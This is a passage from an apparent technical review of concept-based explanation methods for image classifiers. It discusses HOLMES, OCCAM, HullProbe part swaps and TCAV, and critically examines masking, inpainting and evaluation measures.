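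Dibitonto and colleagues did include a chance baseline, but they used it to test all the parts together, not each part separately. They merged the parts' heatmaps into one, weighting each by its drop. They erased pixels from the hottest to the coolest and tracked the classifier's score, and did the reverse by adding pixels to an empty image. For comparison, they divided the photograph into small regions of similar colour and erased or added those in random order. The area under the score curve was 0.58 times that for the random order when erasing (lower is better) and 1.77 times when adding (higher is better).

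This shows that the merged heatmap finds pixels that matter to the classifier. A heatmap that simply covered the whole car would probably beat random regions too, and in fact ordinary Grad-CAM did about as well as HOLMES on these measures. The baseline says nothing about whether the mask for "wheel" matters more than an equally large mask somewhere else on the car. (Deletion scores like these have further problems when they are used to judge sets of concepts, which a later section covers.)

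Not all newer methods use fixed-size masks. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also computes a concept's weight from the percentage drop after blanking out its region, but its mask consists of the pixels where the concept's heat is above the average for that map, so the mask's size varies. The mask can still be much larger than the part, so the random comparison would be just as useful there.

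### Painting concepts out

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, avoid both the part list and the heatmap. Their system combines three ready-made models:

1. Gemma 3, a Google model that takes images and text, lists concepts for the photograph. There is no fixed vocabulary.
2. SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, produces a mask for each concept. Concepts without a valid mask are dropped.
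3. LaMa, an inpainting network, fills the mask with new content that fits the surroundings.

The classifier then scores the edited photograph. The contribution of concept k in photograph x is

s(x, k) = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃_k)

where ŷ is the class that the classifier gave the original photograph, f_ŷ is its score for that class, and x̃_k is the photograph with the concept painted out. The score is positive if the concept supported the label and negative if removing it made the classifier more confident.

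In the researchers' example, the classifier gives a 45% probability that a photograph of a macaw shows a macaw. Painting out the feathers lowers the probability to 14%, a contribution of 0.31. Painting out the beak leaves it at 45%, and painting out the eye raises it to 56%, a contribution of −0.11. Painting out the concept "macaw" lowers it to 0.02%.

This approach reduces two of HOLMES's difficulties. SAM 3's outline follows the object, so the mask for a headlight is the size of the headlight. The concepts come from the photograph, so they can include surroundings such as the road. However, the approach depends on what Gemma 3 happens to include in its output. It is also open to Dalal's objection that a language model adds another opaque component to the explanation.

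HOLMES takes its parts from a knowledge base, whereas OCCAM builds a knowledge graph from its results. The nodes stand for classes, photographs, concepts and pieces of evidence. Each piece of evidence links one photograph to one concept and stores the score, the mask and the edited image. The graph uses RDF, a standard format that records each fact as two things and the relation between them, and OWL, a language for adding formal rules to those facts. Users can query the graph in SPARQL, for instance to list every concept found in a class's photographs, along with the number of photographs that contain each concept and the average drop when it is painted out.

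Its facts therefore describe one network and one set of photographs, while ConceptNet's describe cars. Russo and colleagues also use a program called HermiT to check that the graph follows its rules, such as the rule that a piece of evidence may connect only to images and concepts. This check can find errors in the graph's structure, but it can't detect when a drop was caused by a bad image edit.

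### When the concept is the whole object

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), which needs access to the classifier's activations. CE-FAM trains an extra branch on those activations to imitate CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It then uses the gradients of each concept's score to combine the activation maps into a region for that concept. CE-FAM normally measures a concept's contribution by masking channels inside the network, but for this comparison Russo and colleagues removed its regions from the image, as they did with OCCAM's. They used the same 15,380 photographs from Broden for both methods.

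| Classifier | Average drop, CE-FAM | Average drop, OCCAM | Largest drop per image, CE-FAM | Largest drop per image, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

OCCAM also produced usable regions for 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM, which is a practical advantage, especially for a method that needs only query access. The larger drops are harder to interpret because neither measure adjusts for mask size. The researchers excluded a mask only if it covered at least 99% of the photograph, so painting out nearly the whole image could still count as removing a concept.

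In the macaw example, the concept "macaw" names the whole bird, so painting it out leaves a photograph with no bird. Any competent classifier would then stop predicting "macaw", whether it had been using the beak, the feathers or the overall shape. Yet including this concept raises both measures in the table, the average drop and the largest drop. The percentage drops are 69% for feathers, nearly 100% for "macaw" and zero for the beak. The eye also counts as zero, because a rise in confidence is scored as no change. Over all four concepts, the average drop is 42% and the largest is nearly 100%. Without "macaw", these fall to 23% and 69%.

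Synonyms and broader terms make this worse. According to the system's report on the macaw class, the classifier relies most heavily on high-level category cues, listed as parrot, avian, tropical bird, macaw and plumage. In a photograph of one macaw, the first four terms all refer to the same bird. If SAM 3 outlines the bird the same way for each term, the edited photographs and their scores are identical. The experiment can't show that the classifier uses anything like the category "avian", because no edit removes the avian quality and leaves the macaw. For a photograph of a car, "car", "vehicle" and "sedan" would all score highly for the same reason.

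The report also infers from the small drops for beak and eye that the classifier doesn't primarily use their shape. That could be right, but the masks are small, and the rest of the bird may be enough for the label, as the rest of the car was for classifier D. The edit may also have left something recognisable behind.

A program could use a knowledge graph to remove many of the uninformative concepts. WordNet's type hierarchy links a macaw to parrots and birds, so the program could discard any concept that is the predicted class, a synonym or a broader type, and keep the parts and surroundings. Concepts like "plumage" would need another check, such as testing whether their mask covers nearly all of the object.

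OCCAM stores the area of each concept's mask, and in a further experiment Russo and colleagues use a score adjusted for size to avoid favouring concepts that cover a lot of the image. They tested five classifiers that label images by matching them with text, and removed the most influential concepts one after another. Accuracy started between 0.64 and 0.78, then fell to between 0.22 and 0.29 after one removal and to between 0.07 and 0.14 after three. For the class "volleyball", hair was influential for all five classifiers and smiling faces for two. Findings like these are worth investigating as possible shortcuts.

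Dividing a drop by the mask's area assumes that a mask twice as large should cause twice the drop, which needn't be true, and it can make a tiny concept with a tiny drop look important. Comparing the drop with those from random masks of the same size and shape, placed on the same object, doesn't require that assumption.

### Who rated the reports

OCCAM describes how a classifier handles a whole class by having a language model write a report from the stored results. Russo and colleagues compared supplying those results as plain text, as JSON (a simple structured format), and as a graph that the language model could query. Judges scored each report from 1 to 5 on how well a set of images supported it.

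| Results supplied as | 30 people | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | Gemma 27B | Qwen 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.00 |
| JSON | 4.33 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.40 | 4.00 |
| Graph | 4.70 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.60 | 5.00 |

The graph came first with every judge, but the evaluation covered only five classes, picked at random. One extra point for one class therefore changes a language model's average by 0.2, which is the whole gap between plain text and the graph for both ChatGPT and Gemma. The human raters were non-experts from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their scores for plain text and the graph differed by 0.15. The researchers describe these ratings as a check on the language models, not a formal user study.

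In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the judges' scores are closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the judges compared the reports with images. An image can show whether macaws have plumage, but not whether the classifier uses it. A report that attributes a macaw label to "parrot" and "plumage" is likely to score well even if the drops behind it came from painting out the whole bird.

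### A photograph with a grey hole in it

The percentage drop is informative only if the classifier responds to the edited photograph as it would to a car without wheels. But a network learns from ordinary photographs, and its output for an image unlike them, such as a car with a large grey patch on it, may have little to do with the parts that are still visible.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image covered, most of the network's new predictions were unrelated to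 the photograph.

They also tested each explanation by removing the regions it ranked highest. On the ResNet-50, this changed the prediction about as often as removing randomly chosen regions did.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found a similar result with other networks, including VGG. They hid between 10% and 50% of the pixels, a range that includes HOLMES's 17%. When they filled the hidden pixels with the average colour, which is close to HOLMES's grey, the tests often failed to separate real heatmaps from random ones on convolutional networks.

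These results don't transfer directly to HOLMES, because scattered holes do more damage than a compact one. According to *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026), blacking out isolated pixels creates many artificial edges, which lower a classifier's confidence even when the pixels are irrelevant, while a compact patch creates few. HOLMES's masks are fairly compact, and its merged heatmap beat random regions by a wide margin. Masking itself therefore probably disturbs the classifier less than in the experiments with scattered holes, but without the random masks, nobody can say how much of the 49% this disturbance accounts for.

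The shape of a compact patch can also affect the prediction. Dibitonto and colleagues observed that a constant fill introduces shapes into the image and slightly biases the prediction towards objects with a similar shape. If a mask followed a wheel's outline exactly, it would leave a grey disc under the wheel arch, which might well still register as a wheel, and the measured drop would be too small. Grey fill can therefore either exaggerate or hide the classifier's reliance on a part, depending on the photograph.

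The disturbance also affects newer networks. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to detect brain tumours in scans. Blacking out irrelevant regions changed its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. The problem grew as they covered more of the image. This matters when comparing the effect of removing a headlight with that of removing a whole bird, because the larger mask causes more disturbance as well as removing more evidence.

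There are a few remedies for blank fills:

- Retraining the classifier on images with missing patches helped considerably in Jain and colleagues' tests, but the explanation then describes the retrained network.
- With a vision transformer, the experimenter can drop the patches that contain the wheel, so that the network never processes them and no fill is needed. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer kept sensible predictions this way even with large parts of the image gone. It requires control over how the network runs.
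- Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its output scores. They fit a linear correction so that the scores for images with random patches missing lead to the same labels as the complete images. This needs only the outputs, and it often matched or beat retraining. They tested it on medical data, with images, text and tables.

The last remedy could cancel part of the effect that a test of reliance is meant to measure. Random patches sometimes hide evidence that the classifier uses, and the correction learns to restore the original label in those cases too.

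### When the paint brings the wheel back

OCCAM fills the removed region with realistic inpainting instead of leaving a grey hole, which should disturb the classifier less. But inpainting can fail in other ways, and these failures are harder to notice because the results look natural.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) studied LaMa, the network that OCCAM uses. They wanted better edits for LIME, an explanation method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's responses. In a photograph of rose hips, the mask left a thin rim of the fruit visible, and LaMa used the rim to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the fruit seemed not to matter. In their examples, widening the mask by 8 pixels on every side removed the object, and the confidence fell sharply.

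LaMa seems especially likely to paint a removed wheel back in. Even with a perfect outline, the wheel arch and the other wheel remain in view, and both suggest that a wheel belongs in the gap. If LaMa fills it with a wheel, the drop will be close to zero, and it will look as if the classifier doesn't rely on wheels. Widening the mask would remove more of these cues, but it would also remove some of the bodywork and road, and the effect of removing those would be attributed to the wheel.

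The result can also depend on what fills the space left by the removed part. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs. They compared four inpainting models by eye and chose Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they replaced seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of 44 photographs, which is good evidence that it responds to the seals and not to their surroundings. But when they tried to replace seals with boats, the detector found no seal in one result and reported a seal in a similar-looking one with a confidence of 0.45. A claim about a single photograph should therefore rest on an average over several fills.

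### What a low image distance leaves open

To rule out damage from inpainting as the cause of their drops, Russo and colleagues computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the original and edited photographs. FID compares two collections of images using their activations near the end of Inception, an older image classifier. It summarises each collection by the average of these activations and how they vary together, then computes the distance between the two summaries. Identical collections score 0. OCCAM's edits scored 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on ImageNet-S, the other dataset they used, and the researchers concluded that the drops reflect genuine causal effects.

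These scores are low, but for several reasons they would be low even if the removal were not clean. The most basic reason is that the edits are compared with the originals, which still contain the object. An editor that returned every photograph unchanged would score a perfect 0, and one that painted the wheel back in would come close. *ClickRemoval* (2026), which presents a tool for erasing objects, calls this use of the originals unsuitable for judging removal and compares the edits with object-free images instead.

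FID also describes whole images and whole collections. If an edit changes 3% of a photograph, the unchanged 97% keeps the distance small. *SI-FID* (2024), which deals with images stitched together from several shots, reports that FID is relatively insensitive to distortions in a small area. A smeared patch where the wheel used to be is one such distortion, and the classifier under test may react to it strongly even if FID hardly changes.

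In Lindl and colleagues' tests, LaMa's edits had an FID score of 6.7, compared with 30.5 for flat colour, so LaMa produced far more natural-looking images. (These scores are higher than OCCAM's partly because Lindl and colleagues hid many regions of each photograph at once.) But LaMa was also the network that repainted the rose hips, so a good FID score does not guarantee that the part has been removed. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that FID can also disagree with human judgement and give inconsistent results for different sample sizes.

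Even a flawless edit may produce an image unlike any in the training set, such as a car with clean tarmac where its wheels should be. The classifier's confidence might then fall because the scene is unfamiliar, and not because it normally relies on wheels to recognise cars. No measure of image quality can distinguish between these two explanations.

Checking the edits themselves would give better evidence. The simplest check is to run a separate wheel detector on the edited photograph, which would catch a wheel that the editor had painted back in. To estimate the damage from editing, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) runs the same editor with an instruction to preserve the image instead of removing an object. Any change in the model's answer must then come from the editing process. The paper also separates the removal of objects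 that matter to the task from the removal of objects that shouldn't, such as a tree behind the car. If painting out the tree lowers the score for "car" as much as painting out a wheel does, the drop for the wheel is weak evidence that the classifier relies on it.

These controls may still underestimate the damage from editing, because the sky behind a missing tree is easier to fill in than an empty wheel arch. Replacing the wheel with a different wheel avoids the empty arch. Mohammad and Younis pair such swaps with a same-class control, which they used to attribute about two-thirds of the raw effect on ships to editing and ordinary variation.

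## Swapping parts between images to separate reliance from editing damage

Grey patches and realistic fills both cause editing damage, so an experimenter can instead measure the damage by making the same kind of edit twice, once with a part from an image of a different class and once with a part from another image of the same class. Both edits leave seams, so any difference between their effects should come from the change of class.

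*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as vehicle and dog, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 labelled 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 82.3% when the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and to 76.3% when it came from a random class. Of the total loss of 20 points, only the 6-point difference between the two swaps reflects what kind of background was used.

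*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that placebo edits can pass as real effects without such a control. Alavi's system looks for shortcuts by editing images and checking whether an edit moves the classifier's score more than trivial changes such as flipping or cropping do. By that standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, passed. When the system used placebo edits as the standard instead, none passed.

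*HullProbe* applies the same control to the parts of an object.

### Fitting one ship's hull to another

Mohammad and Younis divide each ship into six cells and replace them with cells from other ships, which they call donors:

1. A segmentation network separates the hull from the superstructure. They trained it on 1,014 ships on which a person had marked the boundary.
2. A program finds the ship's long axis and cuts the ship into equal thirds along it. This gives three hull cells and three superstructure cells. The thirds follow the picture from left to right, so the "forward" cell isn't always at the bow.
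3. The program rotates and scales every ship into a common frame, so that each cell has a counterpart on every other ship. This step is called registration.
4. To replace a cell, the program stretches the donor's matching cell to fit and trims it to the outline of the original. The silhouette and the background stay the same, and so do the pixels of every cell that isn't swapped. Inpainting fills any small gaps.

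Each ship gets four donors of other types and two of its own type.

With six cells, each either original or swapped, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations per donor. Six donors bring the total to 384 classifier runs per ship, which take a few seconds on one graphics processor, so the researchers can test every combination instead of a sample. They put the practical limit at about eight parts, because each additional part doubles the number of combinations. The 12 parts HOLMES lists for an ambulance would need 24,576 runs per photograph with six donors.

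### The influence of one cell

The influence of a cell is the probability that swapping it changes whether the classifier is right:

Inf(p) = average over donors d of Pr[ F_d(z) ≠ F_d(z with cell p switched) ]

Here z records which cells come from the donor, and the probability is over all 64 values of z. F_d(z) is +1 if the classifier gives the ship's true type and −1 if it gives any other. The corrected influence is the value for donors of other types minus the value for donors of the same type:

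Inf_corrected(p) = Inf_other type(p) − Inf_same type(p)

In an example with invented numbers, we test the middle hull cell of a tanker. The other five cells can be in 2⁵ = 32 states. In each state, we compare the classifier's answer when the image has the tanker's own middle hull with its answer when the image has a donor's. Four donors of other types give 128 comparisons, and two donors that are also tankers give 64.

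| Donors | Comparisons | Switches between right and wrong | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other types | 128 | 48 | 0.375 |
| Same type | 64 | 16 | 0.250 |
| Difference (corrected) | | | 0.125 |

Two-thirds of the effect of swapping the middle hull also occurs when the new hull comes from another tanker. Without this control, the middle hull seems to matter in more than a third of comparisons.

Along with editing damage, the subtraction removes any reaction the classifier may have to differences between two tankers in paint, rust and lighting. The remainder measures only its sensitivity to the hull features that distinguish one type from another, which is narrower than its reliance on the hull. This difference becomes important when the part is a wheel.

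### Main effects and interactions

Testing every combination also reveals how parts work together. Suppose we swap only the wheels and windows of a car, and record the share of donors for which the classifier still gives the right answer (these numbers are also invented):

| | Original windows | Swapped windows |
|---|---|---|
| Original wheels | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Swapped wheels | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The main effect of the wheels is the average drop from swapping them. The drop is 0.1 with the original windows and 0.6 with swapped ones, so the main effect is 0.35. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Two separate drops of 0.1 would leave 0.8, but swapping both parts leaves 0.3, so the interaction is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. Swapping only one part at a time would show two small drops and miss most of the reliance.

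Alavi encountered this problem with a network trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues, such as coloured patches and borders. Changing one cue rarely changed the label, because the others were enough to preserve it. A test that counted label changes detected none of the cues in three of five training runs, while a test that measured how far the score moved detected all eight in every run. *HullProbe* also counts label changes, but it should be less prone to this failure because it switches each cell under all 32 combinations of the other cells' states, and in 31 of these at least one other cell has already been replaced.

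For ships, main effects account for 63% of the variation across the 64 combinations, and adding the interactions between pairs of cells raises this to 80%. Mohammad and Younis describe the classifier's response as largely additive, meaning that one number per cell captures most of it. That seems generous, because 63% leaves plenty of room for strong interactions. In the invented example, main effects account for 80% of the variation, even though the wheels matter six times as much once the windows have been swapped.

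### Validation on planted shortcuts

Nobody knows how much an ordinary ship classifier relies on hulls, so the researchers trained classifiers with a hull shortcut they had planted. They compared their measurements with worst-group accuracy, a standard indirect measure of reliance on a shortcut.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, illustrate worst-group accuracy with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land. In training, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Their standard network was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate in its worst group. This gap suggests that the network relies on the background. Measuring the gap requires knowing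 what the shortcut is and labeling every test image for it.

Mohammad and Younis trained classifiers to distinguish two classes of ship by their superstructure. They grafted one of two fixed hulls onto each ship, so that the hull matched the label in 90% of the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. They used three pairs of hulls, five training methods (four of them meant to reduce reliance on the hull) and three random seeds, which makes 45 classifiers. For each classifier, they measured worst-group accuracy and how often swapping one hull for the other changed the prediction.

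Classifiers with more predictions changed by the exchange tended to have lower worst-group accuracy (correlation −0.94). With ordinary training, the exchange changed 56% of predictions and worst-group accuracy was 20%. With the most effective method, which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, the exchange changed 12% of predictions and worst-group accuracy was 65%.

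This is good evidence that the swaps work mechanically and can rank classifiers by their reliance on a hull. But some of the agreement is expected, because both measures record many of the same errors. Exchanging the planted hulls turns a picture whose hull matches its label into one whose hull conflicts with it, and the worst group usually consists of such conflicts. In a harder test, swapping in a third hull that the classifiers had never seen changed 23% of predictions with ordinary training and 12% with the most effective method. The measure therefore doesn't depend entirely on memorised hulls, though the signal is weaker with an unseen one.

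The validation also used the raw rate of changed predictions, without subtracting a same-class control, so it doesn't test the correction applied to the influence figures for ordinary ships and cars.

### Sensitive to the hull, but seldom decided by it

The main results come from a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022, which identified 26 types of ship with 77.6% accuracy. The researchers measured each cell's influence for 277 ships.

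| Cell | Influence, donors of other types | Influence, donors of the same type | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, forward | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Hull, aft | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure, forward | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
| Superstructure, aft | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

Correction lowers the average from 0.18 to 0.06. The three hull cells account for 46% of the corrected total, with a 95% interval from 41% to 52%.

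A classifier can be sensitive to a part that isn't sufficient to determine the label, so this result doesn't mean that the hull decides the label almost half the time. In the conflict test from the first section, which put another type's hull under a ship's own superstructure, the classifier gave the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type only 4.8% of the time, and a third type the remaining 22%.

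The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Influence counts any switch between a right and a wrong answer, including a switch to an unrelated third type. It also averages over many ships whose superstructure has already been partly replaced, where a small change to the hull can change the answer, whereas the conflict test keeps the whole superstructure intact.

How sufficient the hull appears also depends on the test. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines a factor's probability of sufficiency as the chance that the model gives a particular label when the factor is present, over a stated distribution of inputs. This probability can change with the distribution. In a separate test by Mohammad and Younis on 400 pairs, the classifier still gave the ship's original type 39% of the time when only the hull remained,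 compared with 66% when only the superstructure remained.

The classifier assigned the hull's original ship type 39% of the time when the hull stayed in its own photograph and 4.8% of the time when it was moved onto another ship. The likely reason for the gap is that the first hull was unedited and kept its own silhouette and background, while the second was stretched and trimmed to fit. The 4.8% therefore probably understates how often a hull could determine the label under equal conditions. It is still far below 46%, and even in the test more favourable to the hull, the hull preserved the label less often than the superstructure did.

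The researchers also used the hull's share to test six training methods that are claimed to reduce shortcuts without group labels, or might do so. None lowered the share by more than about 0.04, the smallest change the researchers could reliably detect. One method, which randomly replaced the backgrounds during training, raised it by 0.07. The researchers couldn't have used worst-group accuracy for this test, because nobody had identified a shortcut in these photographs or labelled the images for one. It is also unclear whether the share should fall, since the hull is a legitimate clue for some types of ship.

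### Why the wheels came out at zero

The classifier of 196 car models from the first section was also a ConvNeXt-Tiny. Mohammad and Younis divided each car into five parts, which gives 32 combinations, and tested 80 cars that the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Part | Influence, donors of other models | Influence, donors of the same model | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof and windows | 0.680 | 0.205 | 0.476 |
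| Sides | 0.210 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| Front | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.045 |
| Wheels | 0.034 | 0.056 | −0.022 |
| Rest of the body | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The roof and windows had the largest influence in 58 of the 80 cars. This makes sense because rooflines and window shapes vary a lot between models. The small negative value for wheels means wheels from the same model changed the answer slightly more often than wheels from other models, which is probably noise.

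The zero for the rest of the body is odd. This part contains every pixel of the car that doesn't belong to a named part, yet practically none of the roughly 5,000 comparisons with donors of other models changed the classifier's answer. The researchers interpret the zero to mean that this part doesn't help to distinguish models. That interpretation would be safer if they checked that the swaps noticeably changed those pixels.

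The result for wheels is weak evidence about whether a classifier that distinguishes cars from other things relies on wheels, because the alternative in each comparison (the "foil", in Watson and colleagues' term) was always another car with wheels. A classifier could output "car" only when it finds two round black objects near the ground. It would rely on wheels completely, but replacing one car's wheels with another's would never change its output, so the measured influence of wheels would be zero.

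Using boats as donors wouldn't solve this, because the method needs a matching part on every object and boats have no wheels. Trucks have wheels, but swapping them in would test whether truck wheels look different from car wheels, not whether the classifier needs wheels at all.

The same-class control could still be useful in an experiment that replaces a car's wheel with plain bodywork in one copy of an image and with another car's wheel in a second copy. Both edits leave seams in the same place, but only the first removes the wheel. If the score for "car" fell much further after the first edit, that would be evidence that the classifier relies on wheels, though some of the difference could arise because a car missing a wheel looks unfamiliar.

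### Where the correction could fail

The subtraction works only if swaps between types do as much damage as swaps within a type. Mohammad and Younis tested this by choosing donors at random instead of matching their proportions. The fits became worse and the same-type swaps changed more answers, but the hull's corrected share rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a tanker's hull might meet a container ship's superstructure at an angle that never occurs between two tankers. The effect of that mismatch on the classifier would then look like sensitivity to the hull's type.

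The standard procedure also chooses the two kinds of donors differently. Donors of other types are the four closest in proportions among 60 candidates, while donors of the same type are drawn at random. If the random donors fit less well, the correction subtracts too much. Choosing both kinds the same way would remove this doubt.

The researchers suggest repeating the measurement with a generative image editor, whose artifacts would be different. The generated edits would need their own check, because they can leave the cue in place. In Alavi's experiments, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed automatic screening changed the background to the other kind.

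Errors in outlining the parts seem to matter less. On 194 ships, replacing the segmentation network's boundaries with hand-drawn ones changed the hull's share by only 0.01, but shifting every boundary three pixels in the same direction lowered the share by 0.05 or raised it by 0.10. The researchers trust the direction of a comparison but not a gap of 0.03 to 0.05.

The swaps were validated only on ships. The car experiments used planted colour shortcuts and measured the effect of recolouring. This effect again tracked worst-group accuracy closely, but recolouring doesn't test whether a roof cut from one car and fitted to another gives a sound measurement. The method also requires rigid objects seen from a consistent angle, with the same few parts on every example. Side-on cars meet these requirements and aircraft or trains might, but animals don't, because their legs and heads move, and neither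 do most other ImageNet classes.

### What a knowledge graph could add

*HullProbe* doesn't use a knowledge graph. For cars, Mohammad and Younis wrote seven phrases themselves, including "wheel", "windshield" and "car roof", and gave them to a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes. They also chose how to group the outlines. For example, they combined the windshield and roof into one part, so the value of 0.48 can't be divided between the two.

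ConceptNet or hasPartKB could supply the candidate phrases, so each phrase would have a source that others could check. Comparing the part lists of two classes would show which swaps are possible. Cars and trucks both have wheels and doors, so those parts can be exchanged. A car's wheel has no counterpart on a boat, so that case would need the bodywork experiment instead. WordNet's hierarchy of types could help choose the foil. Donors from neighbouring classes, such as vans, would test finer distinctions than donors from more distant classes.

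The swap also needs parts that cover the whole object without overlapping. A graph's part lists can't guarantee this because they have gaps and nested parts, so someone would still have to edit the list and assign the leftover pixels to a separate part. The graph also doesn't show where a wheel is in a particular photograph or how to align it with the wheel in another, so the swap would still need the same segmentation and registration.

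## Measuring sensitivity to a concept inside the network

Editing a photograph has side effects, such as a grey patch, a repainted wheel or a seam. Someone with access to the network's activations can instead move those activations slightly towards the pattern associated with wheels and check whether the score for "car" rises. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for this, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors).

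### From example images to a score

1. Collect images with wheels and images without, for example through a knowledge graph, as Tětková and colleagues do. In one of their tests, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images per concept.
2. Run the images through the network and record one layer's activations for each.
3. Train a linear probe to separate the two groups. It learns one weight per activation. The list of weights, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v, which points from "no wheel" towards "wheel".
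4. For a photograph of a car, compute how fast the score for "car" changes as the activations move along v.
5. Do this for many photographs of cars and count how often the score rises.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S_wheel(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for photograph x, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for "car". The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The TCAV score is then

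TCAV(wheel, car) = number of car photographs with S_wheel(x) > 0 / number of car photographs

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (5, 6) for images with wheels and (2, 2) for images without. The simplest probe takes the difference, (3, 4), and divides it by its length, 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). Researchers also use this method in practice because it is less sensitive to noise than a trained classifier. The formula in *E-TCAV* (2026) gives the same direction when every image either has the concept or lacks it.

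| Car photograph | Gradient of the "car" score | S_wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0.5) | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. For photograph 1, a step of length 0.1 along v would raise the score for "car" by about 0.2. The gradients differ because the later layers aren't linear. If the chosen layer fed straight into the final weighted sum, every photograph would have the same gradient, and the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1.

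### The test against random concepts

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set of negative images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In their experiments, the t-test removed a layer where dots had scored highly for zebras. In the remaining layers, stripes always scored highest. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares a concept's TCAV scores with those of vectors trained on random images.

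Passing the test doesn't show that the vector represents wheels. All 500 runs use the same wheel pictures, so if most of those show a road, the road influences every vector. *α-TCAV* (2026) also treats the concept images as a random sample, but a new sample from the same source would probably show just as many roads. With 500 runs, an average of 0.51 could also be statistically significantly different from 0.5 even if the difference is too small to matter.

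Kim and colleagues' best evidence for TCAV comes from four networks whose cues they could check. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, which matched the class more often for some networks than for others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether each network had learned to use the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV ranked the picture above the caption for all of them. For cucumbers, both the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps instead of TCAV scores identified the more important cue 52% of the time, which is close to chance. However, a caption is much easier to separate from a cab than a wheel is from the road under it.

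### What the count leaves out

The TCAV score uses only the sign of each derivative, so a photograph with a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one with 2.0. A score of 1 means the effect is consistent, but it could still be tiny. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the derivatives instead.

The derivative also describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the score for "car" rises with the wheel activation until that activation reaches 3, then levels off. For a car with an activation of 5, the derivative is zero, even though removing the wheels would lower the score. A positive derivative supports at most the third of the five claims from the first section, that the score changes when the wheel changes. It can't show that wheels are necessary or sufficient for the label.

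Sensitivity to a concept also doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to the score. In the user study for *ConceptExplainer*, a participant asked why every concept had a negative influence on some images of cabs that the network had labelled correctly. This can happen because the derivatives describe how the score would change if the activations moved, not what produced the current score.

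Finally, the result depends on which class, if any, "car" is compared with. In the earlier example, where wheels counted equally towards "car" and "truck", TCAV would be 1 for "car". The derivative of the difference between the two class scores would be zero, which is correct because wheels don't help the network tell cars from trucks.

### Concepts without a single direction

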